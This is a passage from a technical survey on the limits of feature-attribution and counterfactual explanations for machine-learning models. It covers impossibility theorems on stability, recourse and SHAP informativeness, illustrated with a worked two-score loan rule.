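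*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) shows that finding even one minimal subset under the probabilistic test is NP-hard for decision trees, whereas the worst-case version takes polynomial time. For neural networks, finding the smallest subset is at least as hard as an NP search in which every check requires a difficult count over possible inputs. No polynomial-time method can guarantee a subset whose size is within any bounded factor of the smallest unless P = NP.

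They also prove that the same-decision probability becomes monotonic again when it is averaged over all inputs instead of computed for one. In the loan rule with uniform scores, this average is 0.625 with no features fixed, 0.75 with x2 fixed and 1 with both fixed. Dropping features one at a time then always ends at a minimal subset. If the average is over a fixed dataset, this takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time. But the subset describes the model's behaviour across all applicants, so it may leave out the feature that decided a particular person's case.

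## Proofs that stability can conflict with sufficiency and with advice on change

Hitting-set duality relates different explanations of one decision, while stability concerns explanations of different inputs. Comparing explanations across inputs creates a new difficulty, because a short explanation names only some features, and the correct selection can change abruptly as the input changes gradually.

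### Why a minimal sufficient subset has to jump

An applicant with scores of (0.60, 0.40) reaches the loan rule's cut-off of 0.5 only on x1, so {x1} is the only minimal sufficient subset for the approval. For an applicant at (0.40, 0.60), {x2} is the only one. At (0.60, 0.60), either score is enough for approval, so {x1} and {x2} are both minimal sufficient subsets.

If the first applicant's x2 rises gradually to 0.60 and x1 then falls gradually to 0.40, the lender would approve the loan at every point on this path. A method that always reports one minimal sufficient subset has to start with {x1} and end with {x2}, and there is no subset halfway between them. An arbitrarily small change in the scores must therefore replace the whole explanation somewhere on the path.

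The method's tie-breaking rule determines only where the explanation switches. If the method selects x1 whenever x1 passes, the switch occurs when x1 drops below 0.5. If it selects the feature with the larger score, the switch occurs where the two scores are equal. If we write the explanations as (1, 0) and (0, 1), they are √2 apart, and the local Lipschitz ratio at the switch is infinite.

Graded scores don't avoid the problem. Suppose a method gives each feature a number and selects every feature whose number is non-zero. It could gradually reduce x1's number to zero while raising x2's from zero. But while both numbers are non-zero, the selected set is {x1, x2}, which is not minimal. If x1's number reaches zero before x2's becomes non-zero, the selected set is empty at that point, and the empty set is not sufficient because the lender denies people with two low scores.

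The argument for subsets applies to any model where a continuous path joins two inputs with different unique minimal sufficient subsets. The two inputs can be on the same side of a decision boundary. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) points out that a classifier can make the same decision on two inputs for sufficient reasons that share no feature value.

A related theorem in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) covers models whose output jumps. An explanation that is faithful near a jump, in a sense that excludes constant explanations, can't be stable there. The paper suggests smoothing the model, or measuring stability only away from the jumps. Neither remedy helps on the approved path, where the output max(x1, x2) has no jumps and the decision never changes, but the minimal sufficient subset still has to switch.

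A lender could instead report both scores to every applicant. This explanation is sufficient and stable but not minimal. It would lead the applicant at (0.60, 0.40) to believe that the low x2 contributed to the approval, when the applicant would have been approved with any value of x2.

Another option is to list every minimal sufficient subset. On the path above, the list starts as {x1}, gains {x2} when x2 reaches 0.5, and loses {x1} when x1 drops below 0.5, so the whole list never changes in one step. But near the point where both scores equal the cut-off, the lists for two nearby applicants can have nothing in common. The applicants at (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) are 0.03 apart, and their lists are {x1} and {x2}. For realistic models, such lists can also be far too long to read.

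### Recourse sensitivity

Denials don't have this problem under the loan rule, because every denied applicant has the same minimal sufficient subset, {x1, x2}. But denied applicants mostly want to know how to get the loan, and advice on that can also conflict with stability. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023) prove that for some models no attribution method can both be stable and point every person to a change that works.

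They define this second property, recourse sensitivity, with three quantities:

- The utility u(x, y) is what a person at x gets from moving to y. It might be the model's score at y, the increase from f(x) to f(y), or the ratio of the two.
- The threshold τ is the utility that satisfies the person.
- The reach δ is the furthest the person can move. Further constraints can exclude some moves, such as changing one's age or changing more than a few features at once.

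An attribution φ is recourse sensitive if it points towards a satisfactory move whenever the person has one. In symbols, if some permitted y within distance δ of x has u(x, y) ≥ τ, then φ(x) must equal γ(y − x) for some such y and some γ > 0. If no satisfactory move exists, φ(x) can be anything.

This requirement is lenient. The attribution can have any length and point in any direction that works, so the method doesn't have to find the nearest or easiest change. It can return zero only if the person has no satisfactory move or is already satisfied. The difference between a counterfactual and the original input also counts as an attribution, and a method that always finds the nearest counterfactual is recourse sensitive. A method can therefore be recourse sensitive if it doesn't also have to be stable.

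For stability, Fokkema and colleagues require only that φ be continuous, meaning it has no jumps. An attribution with a finite local Lipschitz ratio everywhere is continuous, but a continuous attribution can still change very steeply. A proof that φ cannot be continuous therefore also shows that it cannot satisfy the stricter measures of stability.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem has three conditions. The utility must depend on x and y only through the model's outputs f(x) and f(y). For some pair of outputs z₁ and z₂, moving from z₁ to z₂ must satisfy the person and staying at z₁ must not. The input space must contain a straight line segment longer than δ along which people are free to move. Then, for any positive reach and any threshold, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both continuous and recourse sensitive.

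The conditions on the utility exclude only trivial cases, such as a person whom nothing would satisfy. The claim about models is weaker, because the theorem establishes only that a problematic model exists. Linear models, for example, are not problematic when the goal is to reach a preferred class. But a problematic model can be simple, and Fokkema and colleagues illustrate their proof with f(x) = x².

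Suppose the model has one feature, x, and each person wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can move by at most 1.5. Moving left by 1.5 changes the output by (x − 1.5)² − x², or 2.25 − 3x. This is at least 1 when x is at most 1.25/3, or about 0.417. By symmetry, moving right works when x is at least −0.417. In general, if δ is the largest allowed move and τ is the required increase, both directions work when x is between −(δ² − τ)/(2δ) and (δ² − τ)/(2δ).

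Everyone below −0.417 must move left, so their attribution must be negative, and everyone above 0.417 must move right, so theirs must be positive. If the attribution is continuous, it must therefore be zero somewhere in between. But everyone between −0.417 and 0.417 can make a satisfactory move in either direction, so a zero attribution is wrong for them. No attribution method can meet both requirements on this model.

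The general proof uses a model that outputs z₁ over a central interval and rises to z₂ on both sides. People near either end of the interval can reach only the side closest to them, while people in the middle can reach either side. For models with many features, the proof applies the same function along a line segment.

Whether there is a conflict depends on people's reach. With a reach of 0.8 in the x² example, moving left can raise the output by 1 only below −0.225, and moving right only above 0.225. Nobody between these points can achieve that increase, so the attribution can pass through zero there without depriving anyone of useful advice. The attribution φ(x) = x is then both continuous and recourse sensitive.

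Fokkema and colleagues identify exactly which models cause the conflict when people can change only one feature at a time. For each feature, they mark the region where raising it works and the region where lowering it works. A continuous, recourse-sensitive attribution exists if and only if these regions can be trimmed so that no two touch and everyone who had a satisfactory move still belongs to one. People who are already satisfied need their own region, which also can't touch the others. If one region lies entirely inside another, the inner one is redundant and can be removed. The conflict appears when two regions partly overlap, as they do for x². Fokkema and colleagues expect this in most non-trivial models, including decision trees, neural networks and linear models with an added squared term.

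### How common attribution methods fail

On f(x) = x², SmoothGrad returns 2x at every noise level. This points in the direction that increases f everywhere except at 0, where it gives no direction even though moving either way would increase f. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* proved that the attributions from SmoothGrad and the continuous variant of LIME vary continuously with the input. By Fokkema and colleagues' theorem, each method must therefore fail to give recourse on some model.

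Integrated Gradients can fail for far more people. Fokkema and colleagues take the model f(x) = e^(−x²) with a baseline of 0, for which the attribution is f(x) − 1. This is negative, and so points left, everywhere except at 0. Suppose people want to halve the output and can move by at most 1. Someone at 1.5 could do this by moving right to about 1.72, but the attribution points left, where every point within reach has a higher output. The attribution points everyone above 1 in the wrong direction for the same reason.

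They also tested the methods on a toy image classifier, which accepts a profile picture if the person and the background differ in average brightness by more than about 77 grey levels. It computes this from the square of the difference, so it has the same form as the x² example, with contrast in place of x. For one rejected picture, LIME, SHAP and the gradient-based methods each gave a map with the same value for every pixel. One version of LIME gave a large positive number, SHAP gave a tiny negative one and the others gave zero. A uniform change in brightness has no effect on contrast, so none of these maps provided recourse, although darkening the background would have got the picture accepted.

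### The loan rule with limited reach

Suppose denied applicants can change their scores by a total distance of at most 0.12. Applicant A, at (0.40, 0.39), can get the loan by raising x1 by 0.10 or x2 by 0.11. Applicant A′ has the same scores in reverse, (0.39, 0.40). The two applicants are 0.014 apart, but the smallest change that gets the loan switches from (0.10, 0) for A to (0, 0.10) for A′. These changes are 0.141 apart, which is 10 times the distance between the applicants. For pairs closer to the line where the two scores are equal, this ratio grows without limit.

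The table gives each method's attribution for both applicants, and shows where A ends up after moving 0.12 in the direction of the attribution.

| Method | At A | At A′ | A after a step of 0.12 | New decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest change | (0.10, 0) | (0, 0.10) | (0.52, 0.39) | Approved |
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.52, 0.39) | Approved |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (0.40, 0) | (0, 0.40) | (0.52, 0.39) | Approved |
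| SmoothGrad, noise 0.1 | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.47, 0.53) | (0.49, 0.47) | Denied |
| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | (0.205, 0.195) | (0.195, 0.205) | (0.49, 0.47) | Denied |

The methods that get A the loan give A′ the opposite advice, and the stable methods leave A without a loan. The Shapley values, for example, change by only 0.014 between A and A′, which is also the distance between the two applicants. But a full step in their direction takes A to about (0.487, 0.473), with both scores still below the cut-off, because the step is split between two scores when only one has to reach it. A would need a step of 0.138 in that direction to get the loan.

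It's fair to object that Shapley values divide up the model's output and were never meant as advice on what to change. In that case, a lender shouldn't offer them to applicants as advice, even if they are stable.

No continuous attribution could do better on this rule. An applicant at (0.40, 0.37) can get the loan only through x1, because x2 would have to rise by 0.13. An applicant at (0.37, 0.40) can get it only through x2. For everyone on the straight line between them, a direction works only if it is within 34 degrees of raising x1 alone or of raising x2 alone. Along that line, a continuous attribution would have to turn from one group of directions to the other, passing through directions that fail or through zero, so someone on the line would get useless advice.

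This conflict exists for any reach below 0.5. With a reach of 0.5, every denied applicant can get the loan by raising x1 alone, so a lender could give them all the same advice.

Fokkema and colleagues find a similar pattern for a model that denies everyone inside a circle of radius 1. A continuous, recourse-sensitive attribution is impossible only if the distance people can move is between 1 and 2. If they can move less than 1, those at the centre can't get out, so the attribution can fade to zero there. If they can move more than 2, any single direction gets everyone out. Between these distances, people near the centre can leave in any direction, but those near the edge can't leave by crossing the whole circle, so a direction that works on one side fails on the other.

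### Ways around the conflict

**Convex target regions.** A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Fokkema and colleagues prove that if the model is continuous and the inputs that get the preferred decision form a convex region, then the change that takes an input to the nearest point in that region is both continuous and recourse sensitive. Convexity ensures that there is only one nearest point.

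The loan rule's approval region isn't convex, because it contains (0.60, 0.20) and (0.20, 0.60) but not their midpoint, (0.40, 0.40). If a lender instead required both scores to reach 0.5, the region would be convex. The nearest change would then be (0.10, 0.11) for A and (0.11, 0.10) for A′, so the advice would differ no more than the applicants do.

Under this stricter rule, minimal sufficient explanations would still change abruptly, but for denied applicants. An applicant at (0.40, 0.60) is denied because of x1 alone, and one at (0.60, 0.40) because of x2 alone. A path through (0.40, 0.40) joins them without leaving the denied region, so the minimal sufficient subset must switch somewhere along it. These applicants can have stable advice on change but no stable minimal sufficient explanation.

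Fokkema and colleagues extend the result to goals that depend on where a person starts, such as doubling one's score, if the set of satisfactory inputs changes continuously with the starting point. The smallest change that achieves the goal then also varies continuously wherever it is unique. They consider the convexity requirement very restrictive, since few models complex enough to need an explanation meet it.

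**Explanations that list several options.** If ties cause the jumps, an explanation could include all the tied options. For A, it would list raising x1 by 0.10 or x2 by 0.11. For A′, it would list raising x1 by 0.11 or x2 by 0.10. Fokkema and colleagues suggest replacing continuity of a single attribution with a corresponding notion for sets, which is easier to satisfy.

Leofante and Potyka (2023), in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*, consider a method that lists every counterfactual whose distance from the input is at most the distance to the nearest counterfactual plus a tolerance ε. Ideally, the whole list would change in proportion to the input, but they prove that it can't always do so, because counterfactuals at the very edge of the tolerance drop out after an arbitrarily small step away from them.

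A weaker guarantee is possible. The nearest counterfactual for one input is also on the list of every input that has the same decision and is less than ε/2 away. With ε = 0.02, A's list contains every approved point within 0.12. The nearest, (0.50, 0.39), is also on the list of any denied applicant within 0.01 of A. Raising only x2 leads to (0.40, 0.50), which is 0.11 from A, so that point is guaranteed to be on the lists only of denied applicants within 0.005 of A.

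With continuous features the complete list is infinite, and with discrete features it can grow exponentially with their number, so Leofante and Potyka approximate it. Their program takes the nearest training examples that got the other decision and keeps those that lie in sufficiently different directions from the input. It then moves each one towards the input by repeated halving, stopping just before the decision would change back.

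They compared their lists of at most five options with DiCE's on small neural networks. They perturbed each input slightly and measured how far the options moved, using a measure that emphasises the option with the worst match on the list for the other version of the input. On the three datasets they report in detail, their lists moved 23 to 30 per cent less than DiCE's by the summed changes in each feature, and 37 to 45 per cent less in straight-line distance. So offering a few varied options reduces the instability, but much of it remains. On the diabetes data, the movement was still 0.51, compared with an average distance of 1.13 between the options and the input.

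**More abstract features.** A model can be complicated in its original features but linear in others computed from them. The circle model is linear in the squares of its two features, and Fokkema and colleagues construct a continuous attribution that includes these squares. At the centre, this attribution gives no direction for the original features but indicates that their squares should increase, which means the person should move outwards in any direction.

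The loan rule becomes equally simple if the lender describes applicants by the better of their two scores. A and A′ then both get the advice to raise that score by 0.10, which is stable and always works. But this solution depends on finding features that people can understand and act on. The last layer of a typical neural network is also linear in the features it receives, but advice to increase the 37th of those features would not help anyone.

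Fokkema and colleagues argue that when the purpose is recourse, advice that works should take priority over advice that is stable. *ExSum*, however, counts stability as desirable because slowly varying explanations make it easier to find patterns that generalise. Giving up stability would matter less if jumps in the advice were rare, and in one sense they are. When people want a particular decision and face no constraints, the inputs with more than one nearest counterfactual have measure zero, so a person drawn from a smooth distribution has zero probability of being exactly at one.

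Many people can still be affected, because anyone near a point where the advice jumps is close to someone with very different advice. In the loan rule, ties occur only on the line where the two scores are equal, but if both scores are uniformly distributed, about 5.6 per cent of denied applicants are within 0.01 of that line. The share is much larger if the scores come from two agencies that measure nearly the same thing. If the difference between the scores is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, about 52 per cent of applicants are that close.

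Fokkema and colleagues note that in extreme cases everyone is near a jump. If a model approved only scores at exact multiples of 0.02, every denied applicant would be less than 0.01 from a point where the nearest approved score switches from the one below to the one above. Before accepting the jumps, a lender would need to know how many of its applicants are near one, which can't be determined from the measure of the set of jump points.

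### Rankings across retrained models

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when features are collinear (strongly correlated with each other), no ranking of features by overall importance can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete (ranking every pair). If two features are interchangeable, training with different random seeds produces almost equally good models that rely on them in opposite orders. A ranking that follows each model must therefore flip, while a fixed ranking must contradict some of the models or leave the pair tied. In a survey of 77 public datasets, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 per cent. They regard this as a lower bound because the survey had only 32 per cent statistical power at its 10 per cent threshold, so it probably missed many cases. Averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained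 models reduced the rate of flips to below 1 per cent, but the averaged ranking reports interchangeable features as ties.

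## Proofs on what attribution scores reveal about changed inputs

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that for a large family of methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, no way of reading the scores can reliably identify which changes to an input would help. The result covers more careful readings than the crude one tried with applicant A, who took a full step in the direction of the Shapley values and still didn't get the loan.

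### Completeness and linearity

The methods in this family are complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions for an input always add up to the model's output on that input minus its average output over a baseline distribution. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, every feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model.

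Together, the two properties determine every attribution in such a model. A feature's attribution is its function's value for this person minus the function's average over the baseline. This formula does not depend on how the function behaves just above or below the person's current value, so two models can behave in opposite ways there and still get the same attributions.

Suppose a new lender scores applicants on x1 alone and approves outputs of at least 0.5. Here are three models it might use, each made of straight lines between the points shown:

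| x1 | Rising model | Falling model | Flat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 0.40 (applicant A) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three models output 0.40 for A. If applicants' scores are uniform between 0 and 1, all three also have an average output of 0.50, because the second and third models subtract as much above 0.40 as they add below it. A's SHAP value for x1 is therefore −0.10 under every model. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives 0.40 under every model.

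Suppose A can move x1 by at most 0.12 in either direction. Under the rising model, A gets the loan by raising x1 by 0.10. Under the falling model, any rise within that range lowers the output, and A would have to lower x1 by 0.10 to get the loan. Under the flat model, no change to x1 within that range affects the output. Adding the same function of x2 to all three models wouldn't help tell them apart, since linearity keeps the attribution of x1 at −0.10.

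### No better than guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the use of an attribution as a hypothesis test between two claims about the model, such as "raising x1 by 0.10 gets A the loan" and "it doesn't". A test is any rule that takes the attributions and outputs yes to the first claim with some probability, and no otherwise. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of a yes among models for which the first claim is true, and its specificity is the lowest probability of a no among models for which the second is true.

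The rising and falling models have identical attributions, so the test must return yes with the same probability, p, for both. Its sensitivity is then at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p, so their sum is at most 1. Ignoring the attributions and guessing yes with probability p would do as well.

This argument needs a class of models rich enough to contain such pairs, which is a modest condition. The falling model has only four bends, so a neural network with one input and five hidden units of the most common type can compute it exactly. Networks used in practice are far more flexible.

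The result means that an applicant seeking recourse can't rely on a SHAP value to learn which way to change a feature, or whether changing it would help at all. A's value of −0.10 shows that x1 brings the output below the average. It doesn't establish that x1 is too low, although that is true under the rising model.

The theorem also affects the search for spurious features, which are features a model shouldn't rely on, such as a hospital's marking on an X-ray. An auditor can't conclude from a score near zero that the model ignores the marking. Under the rising model, for example, an applicant with x1 = 0.50 gets a SHAP value of zero even though the output moves one for one with x1. A score can also be nonzero when small changes in the feature have no effect, as with A's −0.10 under the flat model.

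Auditors often average the size of a feature's SHAP values over many inputs instead, and drop the feature if the average is small. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that this can also fail. They construct a model on ring-shaped data where the first feature's SHAP value is zero everywhere on the ring, even though the output depends on that feature. SHAP combines feature values from different inputs, so it also evaluates the model off the ring, and they can choose the model's outputs there to cancel the feature's effect.

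Their remedy is to compute SHAP values over all combinations of feature values in which each value occurs in the data, even if the combination doesn't. If a feature's SHAP value is zero at every such combination, the model doesn't depend on that feature for any of them, and a small average limits how much dropping the feature can change the predictions. In practice, an auditor only has to shuffle each column of the data independently before running SHAP. A large average doesn't guarantee that the feature matters for real people, though, because it may come entirely from combinations that no real person has.

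### Models and questions that escape the theorem

The proof needs a richer class of models than linear ones. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the person's value and the average value. A reader who knows that difference can divide the SHAP value by it to recover the weight, which predicts the effect of any change to the feature. For A, the weight is −0.10/−0.10, or 1. This fails only for a person exactly at the average, whose SHAP value is zero whatever the weight.

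Partial knowledge of the model helps less. If a lender requires that its model's output never fall as x1 rises, that rules out the falling model but not the flat one. Under the flat model, A would need to raise x1 by 0.145, which is out of reach, and A still can't tell from the SHAP value whether the required increase is 0.145 or the rising model's 0.10.

Questions about infinitesimal changes are another exception. The gradient at A is 1 under the rising model, −1 under the falling one and 0 under the flat one. It can distinguish them because it isn't complete. But applicants make changes of a definite size, and a model's output might rise until x1 reaches 0.41 and then fall. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, prove that if the model can be any differentiable function, a gradient can't rule out any pattern of predictions on a finite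 random sample of other inputs, even if the function's steepness has a known limit. The gradient becomes informative only when there is also a limit on how quickly the steepness can change.

There seems to be no published rebuttal of Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, and at least one later method was designed partly to fall outside it. *Prospector Heads* (2024) presents an attribution method for large models that the theorem doesn't cover, because its scores don't have to add up to the prediction. Falling outside the theorem doesn't prove that a method works. The gradient also falls outside it, and still can't be trusted for finite changes to the input.

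### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then answering it by running the model on changed inputs. One query at x1 = 0.50 distinguishes the three models above, because they return 0.50, 0.30 and 0.40. The method requires access to the model but no theory of attribution. A lender has that access, but a denied applicant usually doesn't.

*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) develops this into a replacement for attribution scores in lending. A feature's responsiveness score is the share of permitted changes to that feature that lead to approval. Permitted changes exclude impossible ones, such as getting younger, and include any changes to other features that must follow. Under the original loan rule, if A can raise either x1 or x2 by up to 0.12, the responsiveness score is 17 per cent for x1 and 8 per cent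 for x2.

The number of queries needed depends on how rare the successful changes are. If a share p of the permitted changes works, n random queries miss all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When 1 per cent of changes work, finding one with 99 per cent confidence takes 459 queries. Cheon and colleagues use 500 queries for each feature, so that if none succeeds, they can be 99 per cent confident that at most 1 per cent of changes to that feature would.

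That takes few queries when one feature changes at a time, but many more when several must change together. If approval required 20 features all to land in the right half of their ranges, only about one random change in a million would work, and reaching the same confidence would take nearly five million queries. A smarter search could do better on many models, but the guarantee comes from random sampling.

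Denied applicants often need to change more than one feature to get approval. With a logistic regression model on one public set of credit data, Cheon and colleagues found that 41 per cent of denied applicants could get approval by changing a single feature. Another 37 per cent had to change at least two, and 22 per cent had no way to get it. Applicants in the last two groups all have a responsiveness score of zero for every feature, so the lender has to check combinations of changes before telling any of them that they can't get approval.

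### When a counterfactual is informative

A counterfactual explanation avoids the problem only for the one changed input on which someone ran the model and got the other decision. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) ask what such an explanation reveals about any other input.

Their measure compares two sets of models. The first contains every model in a class that gives the person the same output. The second contains only the models in the first set for which the explanation is also correct. An explanation is informative if the second set has lower Rademacher complexity than the first. Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of models can fit random labels. In each draw, n inputs x₁, …, xₙ are chosen at random, and each gets a label σᵢ of +1 or −1 by coin toss. The complexity is the largest average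 of σᵢf(xᵢ) that any model f in the set achieves, averaged over many draws.

If the class contains all continuous functions with outputs between 0 and 1, the complexity is 0.5, because some function outputs 1 wherever the label is +1 and 0 wherever it is −1. If A learns that an applicant at (0.52, 0.39) would get the loan, this fixes the decision at only one point, which a random sample almost never includes, so the complexity is still 0.5 and the explanation is uninformative. If A also learns that everyone with x1 above 0.50 gets the loan, every model still possible outputs at least 0.5 for those people. If scores are uniform, these people are half of all applicants, and the complexity falls to 0.375.

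Günther and colleagues prove the general version for continuous functions. A counterfactual is uninformative unless it is stable in at least one of two senses, and either is enough to make it informative:

- The counterfactual itself is stable if it lies inside a box, meaning a range for each feature, in which every input gets the new decision.
- It is stable around the input if the original input lies inside a box in which everyone gets the original decision and the same change would reverse it.

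They also define monotonicity, which means that going further in the recommended direction keeps the new decision. Monotonicity alone isn't enough, because it covers only a line of inputs, and a random sample almost never includes a point on a given line.

The first kind of stability excludes the nearest counterfactual. For A this is (0.50, 0.39), which lies on the edge of the approved region, so any box around it, however small, includes points with x1 just below 0.50, where the lender denies the loan. The nearest counterfactual can still be informative. Günther and colleagues' companion paper on informativeness proves that if a counterfactual is certain to be the nearest, it reveals that everyone closer to the person gets the same decision as the person. In A's case, nobody whose scores differ from A's by a total of less than 0.10 gets the loan. Counterfactuals are uninformative when the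 search is guaranteed only to find some input with the other decision, which is the case for most practical programs.

### Stability as a condition and as a rival

The conflict theorem of Fokkema and colleagues shows that a method must give up stability to provide recourse for everyone, whereas here stability makes a counterfactual worth having. The two results are compatible because they apply "stability" to different things. The conflict theorem requires one method's advice to change continuously over all inputs, while the box conditions concern only one piece of advice and the people near one applicant, and need not hold outside the box.

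The loan rule satisfies the second requirement but not the first. With a reach of 0.12, "raise x1 by 0.12" works for everyone with x1 between 0.38 and 0.50 and x2 below 0.50. This box contains both A and A′, the applicant with A's scores reversed, so the two could get identical advice. "Raise x2 by 0.12" works in the corresponding box for x2, and the boxes overlap. A lender has to switch from one piece of advice to the other somewhere in the overlap, which is the jump in the conflict theorem. But anyone who can reach approval with less than the full 0.12 is inside at least one box, so the lender can give them advice that also works for applicants with similar scores.

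### What a card contains

Günther and colleagues propose that whoever provides an explanation should work out these regions and describe them in ordinary language on an explanation card. Their sample card, based on a decision tree, advises a credit applicant to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this advice holds as long as the applicant keeps more than that amount and doesn't open a checking account. Housing and other credits don't matter, but changes in other features, such as job or number of dependants, may alter the decision. The same advice applies to people under 26.5 with no checking account and savings below 100 Deutschmarks.

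A card for A might read: "Raise x1 to 0.52. You will then get the loan at any x2, as long as x1 stays above 0.50. The same increase works for anyone with x1 between 0.38 and 0.50 and x2 below 0.50." The second sentence serves the same purpose as the support in a conjunctive counterfactual, but gives ranges instead of exact values.

For a decision tree, the boxes are easy to find because each leaf is a box, but they can be smaller than necessary. On a second sample card, for predicted income, the advice holds as long as the person's education doesn't exceed a master's degree. The leaf ends there, but the neighbouring leaf may well give people with doctorates the same favourable prediction. A reader could easily mistake the limit of the guarantee for a reason to avoid further study. The researchers leave tests with users to future work.

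The size of the box matters as much as its existence. In the example above, a box that contains 1 per cent of applicants counts as informative even though it lowers the complexity only from 0.5 to 0.4975. The card therefore has to state the box's ranges so that readers can judge whether they could stay within them.

A SHAP explanation is harder to fit on a card. If a person's SHAP values change by at most known amounts across a region, the model's output can change by at most the sum of those amounts. Günther and colleagues prove that the explanation is informative if this sum is small enough. But these limits don't show whether the output rises or falls as an input changes. Under both the rising and the falling model, A's SHAP value stays within 0.05 of −0.10 for every x1 between 0.35 and 0.45, so the two models would still produce the same statement.

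Plotting the SHAP values of similar people can also mislead. In a heart-disease model that Günther and colleagues trained, the SHAP values for age rose with age among a patient's 50 nearest neighbours, yet increasing only the patient's age lowered the predicted risk. The SHAP values for other features also changed. Such a plot shows a feature's effect exactly only if the model is additive. Günther and colleagues prove that if each SHAP value in a region depends almost entirely on its own feature, the model is close to additive there. The error bound grows with the square of the number of features, so SHAP values must meet this condition more strictly when there are many features.

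Their SHAP card therefore adds two lines to the plot, which show the largest and smallest changes in prediction when the program varies that feature for each of the neighbours. When the lines are far apart, the plot doesn't indicate what changing the feature would do. The program produces the lines by running the model on changed inputs, as Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend. The card relies mostly on these queries to answer questions about change.

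### What the theorems leave open for a trained model

Bilodeau and colleagues' guarantee of failure applies to the worst models in a class. A lender has one trained model, and its SHAP values may always point applicants in the right direction. If training produces something like the rising model nine times out of ten, advising everyone in A's position to raise x1 would be right that often, but the advice would be based on experience with training, not on the SHAP value.

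Günther and colleagues' negative results apply to every model in a rich class, not only the worst ones, but they rely on a strict definition under which an explanation is informative only if it excludes some pattern of predictions with certainty. By this definition, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, even additive ones, and so is any finite number of SHAP explanations. An explanation that made some models much less likely without excluding them would also count as uninformative. Günther and colleagues leave a probabilistic version of the definition to future research.

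The same paper shows what a lender could disclose to make explanations informative. If the model is a tree with a known limit on depth, both SHAP values and ordinary counterfactuals are informative. A known limit on the model's steepness also makes counterfactuals informative, provided the lender reports the counterfactual's score. If the output can't change by more than the distance moved, and the counterfactual scores 0.52, everyone within 0.02 of it gets the loan. For large networks, provable limits on steepness are often too loose to be useful.

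Experiments are needed to show how often trained models bend as sharply as the falling model. An ensemble of decision trees that Cheon and colleagues trained on public credit data does. For one denied applicant with a monthly income of 4,100, the only change in income that would have led to approval was a drop of at least 581. Another denied applicant was using 99 per cent of their available credit, and would have been approved at 66 per cent but not at 55.

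## Experiments on whether selected features are sufficient

The proofs so far concern whole classes of models, but a researcher can test an attribution for one trained model directly by keeping the highest-scoring features, masking the rest and running the model again. This is possible even for text and image models far too large for exact methods, but the result depends heavily on how the mask itself affects the model.

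### Keeping and removing the top features

The usual sufficiency metric is the graded version of the fixed-baseline test, measured as a fall in confidence. Let f(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for input x. Let x_S be a copy of x in which the k highest-scoring features keep their values and a mask replaces the others. Then

sufficiency = f(x) − f(x_S)

where f(x_S) is the probability of the same class. A low value is good, because it means that the selected features preserve most of the model's confidence. The value is negative if the model is more confident with the rest of the input masked.

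A partner metric, comprehensiveness, masks the top k features and keeps the others. A large fall is good here because it means the remaining features can't make up for the masked ones.

Applicant B, with scores of 0.60 and 0.58, shows why researchers report both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. With a mask of zero, keeping only x1 leaves the output at 0.60, so x1 has a perfect sufficiency of 0. But masking x1 lowers the output only to 0.58, so its comprehensiveness is just 0.02. A low comprehensiveness can therefore mean either that the selected features don't matter or that other features can replace them. The stricter lender requires both scores to reach 0.5, and its output is the smaller score, 0.58. Keeping only x1 and masking x1 each reduce this output to 0, so x1 has the worst possible sufficiency and the best possible comprehensiveness.

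Both metrics spread through ERASER, a 2020 benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues for text models that show which passages support their answers. A year earlier, Carter and colleagues had used the same idea in sufficient input subsets (SIS), a method that searches for a small set of features that preserves the prediction on its own.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) averaged each metric over four sizes because the score depends on k, keeping or removing 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the words. They compared attribution methods with searches that optimise the metric directly, typically allowing each method 1,000 passes through the model per explanation. Random search, the simplest, draws random sets of words and keeps the best one. It beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons, by up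 to 21.5 points on a confidence scale of 0 to 100. Only their own parallel local search, which starts from ten random sets and keeps any small change that improves the score, consistently beat random search.

LIME doesn't optimise sufficiency, so a direct search has an advantage. Even so, the gap is large enough to show that LIME's top words may not be close to the most sufficient set of that length.

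### Masked inputs and the training data

A text with most of its words masked is unlike anything in the training data, so a model's confidence may fall because of the mask rather than the lost information. Earlier researchers objected that these two causes can't be separated. Hase and colleagues find this objection too weak. They argue that, for a given trained model, replacing the features clearly caused the prediction to change. Their own objection is that the size of the change depends on things that an explanation shouldn't reflect.

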